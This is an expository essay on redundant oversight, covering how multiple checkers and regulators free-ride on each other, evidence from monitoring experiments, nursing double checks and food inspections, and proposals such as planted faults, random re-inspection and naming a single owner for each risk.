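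The right-hand side is the marginal cost of care, the extra cost per unit reduction in the miss rate. It has a minus sign because *c* falls as *m* rises. If all the checkers are alike, *M* equals *m*ⁿ⁻¹. Adding a checker makes *M* smaller, so each checker gains less from being careful and chooses a higher miss rate.

The team as a whole may still do better, since it has more members. Multiplying both sides by *m* and dividing by *B* gives the chance that a fault exists and gets past everyone:

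*q* × *m*ⁿ = −*m* × *c*′(*m*) / *B*.

As the team grows, *m* rises and the marginal cost of care falls. The right-hand side shrinks only if the marginal cost falls by a larger percentage than *m* rises. The ratio of the first percentage to the second is the *elasticity* of the marginal cost, *m* × *c*″(*m*) / |*c*′(*m*)|. Cheng finds that extra checkers reduce the chance of failure only when this elasticity is greater than 1. In that case, a small relaxation greatly lowers the marginal cost of care, so the checkers stop relaxing before they cancel out the benefit of the extra colleague.

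Under the cost function −*k* × ln(*m*), where *k* is a constant, halving the miss rate costs the same whether the checker goes from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The elasticity is exactly 1, so adding checkers doesn't change the team's miss rate. If the expected penalty *q* × *B* is 100*k*, a lone checker misses 1% of faults. Two checkers miss 10% each and three miss 21.5% each, but in both cases the team still misses 1%. The total cost of effort also stays the same, because each new member takes over some of the others' work.

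It can be worse than that. With a cost of (*k*/2)(1 − *m*)² and an expected penalty of 0.9*k*, the first-order condition becomes

0.9 × *m*ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − *m*.

A lone checker misses 10%. With two checkers, each misses 52.6%, and together they miss 27.7%, nearly three times as much as the lone checker. Three together miss 25.7%. The figure keeps falling as the team grows, but it takes 22 checkers to do better than one. This cost function relaxes Cheng's assumption that the cost of eliminating all misses is infinite, setting it at *k*/2 instead.

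| Checkers | Logarithmic cost: each misses | Logarithmic cost: all miss | Quadratic cost: each misses | Quadratic cost: all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 52.6% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 1% | 63.6% | 25.7% |

Nobody knows which cost function describes a real inspector, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out common causes, which would make extra checkers even less useful. But the temptation to relax depends on checkers not being penalized for missing a fault that a colleague catches. If each checker were penalized for every fault they personally missed, *M* would drop out of the condition, and the number of colleagues would no longer affect each checker's effort. In the quadratic example, two checkers would miss 10% each and 1% together, as in Landau's argument. The difficulty with this penalty is that somebody has to find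 out what each checker missed.

Cheng's checkers all want the same thing, but government agencies often have their own policy aims. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a lawmaker who decides how many agencies to give a task to, knowing that they may not share the lawmaker's aims. Adding agencies can help when none of them shares those aims, but it helps less if even one roughly does. It can also be unnecessary if the lawmaker can take the task away from an agency. As in Cheng's model, several agencies can do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others.

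Ting's model gives a different reason for having a second regulator. The hospital's X-ray software might need one because the device assessor is too sympathetic to the firms it assesses, even if its tests are excellent. A second regulator with different aims would then help, but an equally lenient one with different methods would not provide the same benefit. Different aims may also reduce free-riding, as they do in Barbieri and Konrad's model of rule-making.

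### Experiments on shared checking

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have measured free-riding directly. In one series of experiments, participants ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. They could check each diagnosis by opening the raw readings, but this took time away from their other tasks.

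An early experiment by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) compared people who believed they were monitoring alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring too. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports that those who thought they had a crewmate made fewer checks and were at greater risk of missing a failure. But the people working alone checked so much that a pair could do little better, so the experiment couldn't show whether two people who each check less are still better than one diligent person.

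Cymek and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 participants each had 144 automated diagnoses to check. People working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people who thought they had a partner checked about 85. When the researchers combined partners' records, counting a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it, pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people as diligent as the solo workers, choosing independently what to check, would have covered about 137. The automated system never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many faults they found.

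Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, supplied the missing measure in two further experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and adding the second person did improve the result. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had found a similar effect with 46 participants, although the prospect of individual feedback reduced the slacking but did not clearly remove it. Both results fit the change to the penalty in Cheng's model.

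People can also become less attentive without appearing to. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received boards on which an industrial robot had apparently already marked the defects, and had to catch any it had missed. The images were blurred except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. The robot marked every defect correctly in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five.

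Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. The two groups searched for about the same time, uncovered about the same area and said they had tried equally hard, so a manager who judged them by hours worked or area covered would have missed the difference. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those who followed the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. The size of the difference is uncertain because the analysis included 42 participants and only five defects could reveal it.

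The second check was still worth having. The robot missed about 5% of the defects, and the people who checked after it caught roughly two-thirds of those. More attentive people would have caught about five-sixths. If these figures are right, reliance on the robot doubled the share of defects that both missed, from about 0.8% to about 1.7%.

#### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a medicine before giving it, which allows a much larger test of second checks. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports a study in which observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

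Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always carried one out, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out a dose for the other to confirm. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between these required double checks and the number or severity of errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

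Thirty-six cases are far too few to show that independent double checks don't work, and not all of the results were negative. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they checked. People may check more carefully when they have decided that a check is needed. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so nurses may also have double-checked when they had more time, or more careful nurses may have done so more often.

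Results from simulated emergencies are more discouraging. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made before the double check and could still have corrected, but the check caught none of them. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step that contained the error and did not notice it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken double-checks. Interruptions, heavy workloads, fatigue from the volume of checking and the lack of an available second nurse all contribute. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question what a senior colleague has prepared. There is still little good evidence that double-checking reduces errors, and Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving double-checks for higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and space to do them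 independently.

### From individuals to institutions

The participants in these experiments were nurses or, in the laboratory studies, mostly students. There is less evidence on whole agencies, and it covers the costs of overlap more than the faults overlap catches. For instance, *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, links redundancy among Chinese agencies to higher compliance costs for contractors in public-private partnerships. So any conclusion about how much two regulators free-ride on each other is partly a guess.

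This incentive probably applies to regulators too. The head of an agency with too few inspectors has good reason to send them where nobody else is looking, as Cheng's checker does. Two accounting firms that share an audit face the same temptation. If the other body really is checking, moving inspectors elsewhere can be sensible, because the agency is then relying on that body's work.

However, the experiments may well understate the danger, because agencies can fail in a way that the laboratory pairs could not. The slackers in the 2016 experiment still made three-quarters as many checks as people working alone, whereas an agency can drop a test altogether, and the other agency may have dropped it too. Participants also knew exactly which task they shared, while the FDA and the Massachusetts pharmacy board stopped exchanging information about NECC.

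Accountability could make agencies either more or less careful. An agency answers to its own managers, courts and legislators, which resembles the individual feedback that kept participants careful. But this helps only if somebody discovers what that agency missed. Buzbee's argument about the regulatory commons suggests that blame is often spread across everyone involved, in which case each agency faces a smaller penalty than Cheng's model assumes. The effect also depends on who knows about the overlap. An inspector who has never heard of the other regime cannot slack off because of it, although the official who set the inspector's budget might have relied on it.

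Checks in institutions can also fail together for reasons that laboratory experiments remove by design. Each participant in the control-room experiments could open the raw readings, whereas an overseer often sees only what the company provides. Sending five more inspectors to the room of commercial machines at Theranos would have added no protection, because they would all have seen the same machines.

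Responsibility for a risk can also be lost between two assessments. Downer describes an example from aviation. An aircraft with backup systems needs something to decide when to switch to the backup, and that can itself fail. If the manufacturer uses a computer, it has to show that the computer is extremely reliable. If it gives the decision to the pilot, the pilot's reliability becomes a matter for those who assess flight crews, and the calculation for the aircraft looks better even though the aircraft may be no safer. Leaving the missing-scan failure to the radiologist would have a similar effect if nobody had tested whether radiologists notice it.

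### When to keep a second check

A second check is most likely to be worth adding if it uses different evidence and a different method, and if the checker reaches a result before seeing the first one. Different evidence protects against a bad document or a misleading sample, and a different method protects against a blind spot in the test itself. Reaching a result independently protects against the suggestion that affected most of the nurses' checks, and perhaps against the inattention of the students who followed the robot.

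In the X-ray case, a second body that repeated the device assessor's accuracy test on the same scans would share the assessor's evidence and method, even if it worked in complete isolation. It would do better to take cases from the hospital's own archive, withhold some of the images and look for invented findings in every field that the software fills in. It should also record its verdict before reading the assessor's report, then use any disagreement to decide where to look next.

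An organisation can measure how much two checks overlap by giving both the same set of products with known faults. Suppose it plants 1,000 faults and each check misses 100. If about ten get past both, the misses are unrelated. If about 26 do, roughly a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause, and if nearly all 100 do, the second check adds almost nothing. A regulator that can plant only a few dozen faults will get a rough answer, because few will escape even one check. The exercise would also show which faults each inspector missed, so inspectors could get individual feedback.

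A check that fails part of this test may still be useful. Repeating a calculation with the same figures and method will catch a careless error if the second person hasn't seen the first answer. It therefore makes sense to try changing the order of work before dropping a weak second check. Asking a nurse to calculate the dose before hearing a colleague's figure requires no new equipment, only a second nurse with a few uninterrupted minutes.

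## Keeping reviewers attentive and cutting duplicate checks

Some second checks duplicate the first however the reviewers arrange their work. Besides the reviewer's fee, they take up the company's time, because it has to supply documents, host visits and answer questions twice. The reviewer also has to concentrate on a product that somebody has already examined, and may be tired by the time the next one arrives.

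*Reviewer fatigue* occurs when a reviewer finds fewer faults as the volume of checking grows. A tired reviewer misses faults even when working alone, so fatigue differs from free-riding and needs a different remedy. Individual feedback made the paired monitors in the Berlin experiments more careful, but it will do little for an inspector who is tired after hours in hot kitchens.

### An inspector's working day

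The best evidence on tired inspectors comes from restaurants and other food businesses. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. Each inspector was responsible for a territory, so free-riding on a colleague is an unlikely explanation for what they found. They compared each inspector's visits to a business only with the same inspector's other visits there, so a lenient inspector or an unusually clean kitchen could not produce the results.

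Inspectors recorded fewer violations as the day went on. They also recorded fewer when a visit could keep them past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel predicted when each visit would end from the length of the previous inspection at the same place. The table gives the estimates from their *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, which separates critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness, from lesser ones.

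| | All violations | Critical | Noncritical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra hour already spent inspecting that day | 3.73% fewer | 2.86% fewer | 4.30% fewer |
| Visit likely to run past the usual finishing time | 5.0% fewer | No clear change | 6.29% fewer |

At that rate, after four hours of inspections, an inspector records about 14% fewer violations than at the start of the day. The estimate for critical violations is less certain than the others. The 2017 version, which counted earlier visits instead of hours, found no clear effect on critical violations, so there is only weak evidence that tired inspectors miss more of the most dangerous faults.

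The two rows of the table probably have different causes. With each hour of inspecting, visits became 3.1% shorter and inspectors recorded violations at a slower pace, which is what fatigue would produce. Visits at risk of running late were 4.3% shorter, but the pace hardly changed. Ibanez and Toffel think those inspectors mainly wanted to go home on time.

Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors left the cleanest businesses until last and found a tiny tendency in the opposite direction. Businesses inspected near the end of a shift had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the rest. The inspectors they interviewed thought it unlikely that kitchens become cleaner during the day, and a sink that is broken in the morning is usually still broken in the afternoon. The model also controlled for the time of day. When they controlled for each hour separately,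 the effect of a late finish was no longer statistically significant, though the effect of earlier work remained.

The analysis treats a lower count as a sign of missed violations, on the assumption that inspectors overlook problems but do not invent them. This assumption is harder to check, though inspectors supported it in interviews.

These figures also suggest how many violations inspectors miss because of a duplicate visit. Suppose an inspector spends the first hour of the day on an unnecessary visit and then inspects four other businesses. An average inspection takes about an hour and turns up 2.4 violations, so a fall of 3.73% at each of the four means missing roughly a third of a violation in total. The inspector would have found about 2.4 by spending that first hour at a business that was due for inspection, so most of the loss comes from the inspection that didn't happen and only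 a little from tiredness.

Familiarity also appears to reduce inspectors' attention. Inspectors returning to a business recorded about 11% fewer violations than inspectors who were new to it. In a study of Florida restaurants, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, and attributed the difference to closer attention. An agency may be able to get a fresh look by rotating its inspectors, without adding a visit.

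### Repeated warnings

Clinicians face a similar problem when software warns them about drug interactions or reminds them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of these messages to 112 primary-care clinicians. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders repeated a message about the same patient from the same year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during an appointment, and a further 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

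Clinicians' acceptance of reminders did not depend on how many patients they saw. It also did not decline over the months after a new reminder appeared, as it would have if they had simply grown used to it. Ancker and colleagues concluded that clinicians were struggling to pick out the useful messages from the rest. The study took place in outpatient clinics, and hospital wards may differ. It also counted acceptances, not injuries, and a doctor may be right to dismiss the third reminder about the same test. Still, the study is a reason to worry about overseers who send each other every report they produce. An official who receives forty reports, thirty of which repeat known findings, may well miss an important one.

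### What several regulators cost a company

For the burden on companies, the most systematic evidence is the study of the Federal Register by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. They used software to sort the Register's text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, by grouping words that tend to appear together. Then they worked out what share of each year's words on a topic came from each agency. If those shares are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the topic's fragmentation score is

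*F* = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

A topic that only one agency writes about scores 0. If one agency writes 95% of the words and another writes 5%, the score is 0.095. If each writes half, it is 0.5. Nuclear materials scored under 0.4, while freedom of information, which concerns almost every agency, scored about 0.95.

To score each company, Kalmenovitz and colleagues averaged the topic scores, weighting each by the share of the company's annual report that dealt with that topic. A company that devoted 60% of its report to the topic scoring 0.095 and 40% to the one scoring 0.5 would score 0.257. To check the method, they confirmed that agencies' documents named high-scoring companies more widely.

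In the December 2022 draft of the study, when a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its overheads the following year were higher by about $1 for every $100 of assets. Productivity fell by 3.2% of a standard deviation, and return on assets fell by nearly 5% of a standard deviation. Sales growth was 4.2% slower and asset growth 5.7% slower. Companies also took on more staff, possibly to deal with the extra requirements. The published study, which covers 60,573 company-years, also finds that fragmentation deters new firms from entering an industry and makes small ones more likely to leave.

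The effects are modest, and the study was not a randomized experiment. A company that moves into a new line of business might acquire new regulators and new costs at the same time. But the results were similar when Kalmenovitz and colleagues excluded companies that had changed industry or whose assets had changed by more than a fifth. They also controlled for the total amount of regulation on each company's topics.

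Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute the harm from fragmentation more to inconsistent requirements than to duplicated ones, because fragmentation did less harm where agencies wrote documents jointly and could remove contradictions. But fragmentation's effect on overheads was only about a fifth smaller for companies that dealt mostly with topics covered by joint documents. Joint drafting therefore seems to have left most of the burden in place, and it is unclear how much of that was duplication.

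The study measures burden and cannot show whether overlapping regulators miss fewer risks or more. Its outcomes don't include accidents, fraud or contaminated batches. A company that spends more on compliance may be safer as a result, or it may be duplicating paperwork. The score also reflects how many agencies write about a topic, and two agencies can write about drug safety without testing the same vial. Abolishing a particular check would therefore require evidence about that check.

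### How to remove a duplicate check

Removing a check carelessly can create assumed coverage. Suppose the hospital in the X-ray case runs its own accuracy test on the same public scans as the device assessor. If the hospital drops its test because the assessor has one, and the assessor does the same because the hospital has one, nobody tests the software, even though each decision is sensible on its own.

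To avoid this, the organisation should first establish that the two checks match in question, method and evidence. It is better to compare the faults each body found in products that both examined, perhaps the last fifty, than to rely on the titles of their reports. If the check due to be removed caught faults that the other missed, either the checks differ or the remaining checker is careless, and removing the check would lose protection in both cases. The organisation should also ask who else uses the results, because an insurer or a foreign regulator may be relying on a check without having told the people who carry it out.

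The two bodies then agree in writing which of them will keep the check. It should be the one with clear power to demand the evidence and enough trained staff to examine it. A regulator cannot give up a test required by statute through such an agreement, but the law may let it rely on the other body's finding. If the law does not, the legislature has to change it, as the European Union did when it took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. Some resistance is likely, because officials may have personal reasons to defend a check that adds nothing. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that staff promotions in American federal agencies rose with an agency's activity, particularly when it expanded into topics outside its core expertise.

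The agreement also needs a handover date and a rule for cases in progress. Suppose a firm applies in March for a decision due in June, and the handover is in April. Each body could reasonably think the other is responsible for the application. The body keeping the check should confirm the date and list the cases it has accepted.

The old check should continue until the remaining one has passed a test. Meanwhile, the organisation has to judge the remaining checker on its own results, because a combined score would hide any reliance on the check that is about to end. Once the old check ends, the coverage table should record that the body that gave it up now relies on the other body's finding, and when it will next ask to see one. That body could also keep re-examining a small random sample, which takes much less work than repeating everything.

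### Finding out whether reviewers still look

A reviewer who finds no faults may have examined good products or may have stopped looking. To find out which, someone has to compare the reviewer's findings with a known answer, by planting faults or having a second person look again.

#### Planted faults

Airports routinely plant faults by using software to insert an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener notices the image and presses a button, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records a hit. If the screener lets the bag through, the software records a miss and points out the image. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might work for decades without seeing one, so this is almost the only way to measure how well screeners detect bombs on the job.

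The method could work for other kinds of review. A hospital could occasionally send the radiologist a draft report written without a scan, and count how many of these drafts the radiologist refuses to sign. It would have to use a fictitious patient, or have someone ready to withdraw the draft before it affected anyone's treatment. It should also count false alarms, because a radiologist who rejects every draft will catch all the planted ones.

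Small numbers of planted faults give unreliable results. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. Showing that a reviewer's rate falls from 90% in the morning to 80% in the afternoon would take about 200 planted faults in each half of the day. Most organisations would have to pool results from several reviewers to detect fatigue.

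Planting faults may improve attention as well as measure it. Ibanez and Toffel found that, for each additional violation inspectors recorded at one business, they recorded about 1.7% more at the next. Finding something seems to make people look harder, though it is a guess that planted faults would have the same effect. The method's main weakness is that it tests only for faults somebody thought to plant. Screeners may also learn to recognise the stock images, and would then score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

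#### Random re-inspection in Gujarat

Re-inspection can catch faults that nobody planted. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested re-inspection in the Indian state of Gujarat as part of a larger reform (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). State rules required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Many audits were priced below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggested that some auditors were not taking them.

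The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years, and put roughly half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. The other factories paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

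Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, with 73% of the readings falling just below it. The colleges repeated the measurements and found 59% of the factories over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new rules, such false reports were about 80% less common, and factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories appear to have cut it most.

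The whole improvement can't be credited to re-inspection, because the new rules also changed who chose the auditor and who paid, raised the fee and later rewarded accuracy. The sample was too small to test these changes separately, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. However, some auditors worked under both sets of rules. When the colleges had recently re-inspected one of an auditor's factories, that auditor's reports became more accurate at factories under the old rules, where auditors had not expected anyone to check. This suggests that re-inspection has an effect of its own, though Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to those reported under the old rules. This suggests that pay had a separate effect, provided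 nothing else changed at the same time.

No comparable estimate exists for the effect of changing who picks and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues argue that re-inspection would be a weak incentive without that change, because auditors who want factories to hire them again would still profit from a reputation for leniency. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so recruiting better people was not the only reason reporting improved.

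Re-inspecting a fifth of the work can deter cheating and costs much less than repeating it all. If the readings to repeat are chosen randomly and independently, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. Repeating readings in clusters, with several from one factory, gives less protection.

The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, which made an invented reading easy to recognise but could not have exposed an error in the standard procedure. Testing a sample with a known concentration of the pollutant would have exposed such an error.

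## Giving a risk one owner

Neither overseer in the X-ray case had to explain afterwards why it hadn't tested for a missing scan. Better tests and rested reviewers don't fix that lack of accountability. One remedy is to name a single owner for each risk before anything goes wrong.

### What an owner answers for

Under *exclusive ownership*, exactly one body must answer for whether anyone checked a given risk. The owner may run the test itself or rely on somebody else's, but it must account for the lack of an adequate test. It can't excuse the lapse by saying it thought another office had covered the risk, because finding out was its job. Other bodies keep their powers and may still examine the risk, since only the duty to answer is exclusive.

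*Exclusive jurisdiction* is a different arrangement because nobody else may act. The European Commission, for example, has exclusive powers over general-purpose AI models, which its AI Office exercises. If the device assessor had exclusive jurisdiction over the missing-scan failure, a model supervisor who found the problem could do little more than notify the assessor. A *coordinator* has too little power instead of too much. It can call meetings and circulate papers, but it can't order a test or settle a disagreement, so nobody can fairly blame it when the test doesn't happen.

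An owner that has no means to check a risk can only take the blame when something goes wrong. It needs the legal power to demand a test and to stop a product that fails. It also needs access to records and premises, which NECC at one point refused the FDA. Its staff must understand the technology, and its budget must grow with its workload. Li's *An Economic Analysis of Regulatory Overlap and Regulatory Competition* reports that China's commerce ministry had fewer than 1,000 permanent officials at its headquarters when the country's stock of foreign investment reached about $2.7 trillion.

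The owner should also be required to report what it did not check. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped a test or ran it and found nothing. The report should go to whoever sets the owner's budget, since a long list of unchecked risks may mean the budget is too small.

### Four premises and their weak points

The argument for exclusive ownership runs as follows:

1. Checks are more likely to happen when somebody must answer for leaving them out.
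2. Sharing that duty among several bodies weakens the effect.
3. Naming one owner restores it.
4. The protection this adds is greater than the protection lost when other bodies, no longer answerable, look less often.

The Berlin experiments on individual feedback support the first premise. But the Massachusetts pharmacy board was answerable for NECC and still treated it leniently. Fear of blame can also distort the check. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a British government taskforce, criticises a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. It says people in that system protect themselves with complex procedures, then excuse poor outcomes by pointing out that they followed them. An owner who fears blame in this way may document a check thoroughly but carry it out badly. The first premise therefore gives more reason to expect that a check will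 happen than that it will be done well.

#### Does sharing really weaken the duty?

Theorists of regulatory competition would reject the second premise. As Li summarises their case, a second agency does more than step in when the first one fails. Agencies that share a field alert each other to problems, which saves the legislature some of the work of monitoring them, and competition keeps each agency vigilant. Firms also find it harder to *capture* their regulators, or win them over to serving the industry's interests, provided each agency has only part of the information and acts without knowing what the other is doing.

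Li, a lawyer who had represented multinational companies before Chinese agencies, found nearly the reverse in China's approval of foreign investment. An investor needed permission from a chain of agencies, each with a veto. No agency feared being the only one to blame, and once the first had agreed, the others usually followed and spent their time on trivia. One could argue at length over whether a company's Chinese name should come before its English one, and another could make the parties sign every document again in black ink.

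The carmaker Geely dealt with this system after it bought Volvo in 2010. The agencies classed Volvo as foreign because its registered address was in Sweden, although its only shareholder was Chinese. Volvo could therefore build cars in China only in partnership with a Chinese manufacturer. None of the agencies would use its discretion to correct this. After two and a half years of dealing with one of them, Geely gave up and accepted the label, and Volvo eventually took on Geely as its Chinese partner.

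This evidence comes from one country's permit system, and Geely suffered from needless restriction, not a danger that everyone missed. Li also thinks overlap works better in law enforcement, where anyone can see which agency caught the offender, than in approvals, where everyone who signed shares responsibility.

Li argues that a chain of vetoes makes capture easier, because a firm that wants to keep a rival out of the market needs to win over only one agency. This argument also doesn't fully apply to safety, because a firm that wants approval for its own dangerous product has to win over every agency, unless the later ones simply follow the first.

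Li's model of two agencies gives a clearer reason to expect trouble. Each agency decides whether to work at detecting a violation. If it works, it succeeds with probability *p*, at a cost *c* that is smaller than *p*. Both agencies gain one unit if either succeeds. When one is already working, the other raises the chance of detection by only *p*(1 − *p*), so both will work only if

*p*(1 − *p*) ≥ *c*.

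Suppose *c* is 0.2. Two mediocre agencies that each detect 60% of violations will both work, because the second adds 0.24, which is more than *c*. If the agencies are good and each detects 90%, they won't both work, because the second would add only 0.09. One good agency working alone would still catch more than the mediocre pair. But the model doesn't determine which one should work, and if each expects the other to, neither does. Naming an owner prevents this assumed coverage by telling both agencies who is supposed to act.

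Li suggests rewarding an agency only when it detects a violation that the other missed, and concludes that both would then work under a much looser condition. But this leaves out the cost of effort, *c*. With it included, working is worth *p*(1 − *p*) − *c* and idling is worth nothing, so both agencies work only if *p*(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*, the same condition as before. Crediting each agency with everything it detects, even if the other detects it too, would be better. Each would then work whenever *p* is greater than *c*, which the model assumes. As in Cheng's model of free-riding, a second body keeps working if it is held accountable for its own results.

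#### Weak owners and new boundaries

The third premise fails if the owner is incompetent or captured. Before the insurer AIG collapsed in 2008, it had a single, weak federal supervisor for the whole group. With several overseers, at least one might be good.

Every assignment also creates a boundary, and Li expects ambiguity there however carefully the legislature drafts the law, because circumstances change. Moving a boundary is risky too. Fingleton gives the example of Winfrith, a British nuclear site where contractors were stripping asbestos from an old reactor. After four years, the regulator changed, and the approved work plan was withdrawn as a result. The site's operator had to obtain an asbestos licence even though its contractor already held one. The work itself did not change, but the delay lasted a year and cost about £8.5 million. Here the confusion produced a duplicate requirement,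 but a careless transfer could just as easily leave the asbestos with no regulator.

American merger control avoids some of this by assigning cases one at a time. Companies planning a large merger notify both the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which then agree on one of them to review it. This is usually the agency with more experience of the industry, so steel mergers go to the department and drug mergers often go to the commission. Only that agency carries out the expensive second stage of review, which no more than 4.5% of deals reached in any year from 2004 to 2013. It is less clear which agency will take a case in industries that both want, such as computing. In 2002 the government tried to settle this by dividing up industries in advance, but gave up when members of Congress objected.

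The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign takeovers for threats to national security, also assigns its cases individually. The Treasury, which chairs the committee, picks another agency to co-lead each review. The lead agencies generally monitor any conditions the committee imposes, so they remain responsible after the deal closes.

#### What the other bodies stop doing

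The fourth premise compares two quantities that nobody has measured, but an example shows what would have to be true for it to hold. Suppose two regulators share a risk, and each independently tests for it half the time. At least one of them tests for it 75% of the time, so a sole owner would have to test for it more often than that to be an improvement. If the two regulators tend to neglect the same risks, the threshold is lower, and it falls to 50% if they always neglect the same ones.

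Giving a risk one owner might also make outsiders' warnings less effective. A body that is no longer responsible for a risk has less reason to report what it sees, and the owner may resent advice from people who won't share the blame. Being named the owner would hardly have made the Massachusetts board more receptive to Colorado's report about NECC.

### How a second checker and a default owner help

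A second checker tests the owner's work without taking over the duty. It can expose a weak owner, and often a captured one, if it has its own access to the product and is paid by somebody other than the owner. It doesn't have to repeat all of the owner's work. In the example above, testing a random fifth of the risks would lower the rate the owner has to beat from 75% to about 69%. The second checker is also well placed to receive outside warnings. The owner should have to answer each warning in writing within a fixed time and send the second checker a copy, so that there is a record if the owner ignores one.

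The default owner is responsible for any risk that no other body has accepted, including risks no one had thought of when the assignments were made, until another body takes it over in writing. Two agencies can then argue for months about where their responsibilities divide without leaving the risk unattended.

Some of the objections still apply. An owner may be less careful because it expects the second checker to catch its mistakes. It has less reason to relax than an equal partner would, though, because it is still responsible for those mistakes. A company that misleads the owner can mislead the second checker in the same way if both rely on its documents. The default owner will tend to receive the strangest risks, which it may have neither the staff nor the money to examine. The arrangement also won't help much if the owner, the second checker and the default owner all report to a minister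 who would rather not know about the risks.

The case for exclusive ownership is good where each body expects another to act. It is weaker where the bodies know about the risk and choose not to act, or where overlapping bodies already test independently and find different faults. In the latter case, taking the duty away from one of them might do more harm than good.

### Named managers in British finance

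The Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires British financial firms to assign responsibilities to individuals. It began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis showed how easily executives could blame a failure on a committee. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers.

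The regulators publish a list of *prescribed responsibilities*, such as the firm's defences against financial crime, and the firm must assign a senior manager to each one that applies to it. Every senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*. Banks and other large firms also keep a *responsibilities map*, which shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. These firms must put a senior manager in charge of each part of the business, so no activity should be missing from the map. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

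The regime assigns risks to owners inside a firm, but it does not settle which regulator is responsible for checking them. A bank supervised by both the FCA and the PRA has to read two sets of rules.

There is little evidence on how well the Senior Managers and Certification Regime works. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published an evaluation in 2020 that drew heavily on surveys and interviews, in which most firms said the regime had improved behaviour. But they were telling this to their own supervisor, and the evaluation did not measure whether firms now miss fewer risks. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports that later consultations found a widespread wish to streamline the regime without losing its benefits, so firms probably see it as more than paperwork.

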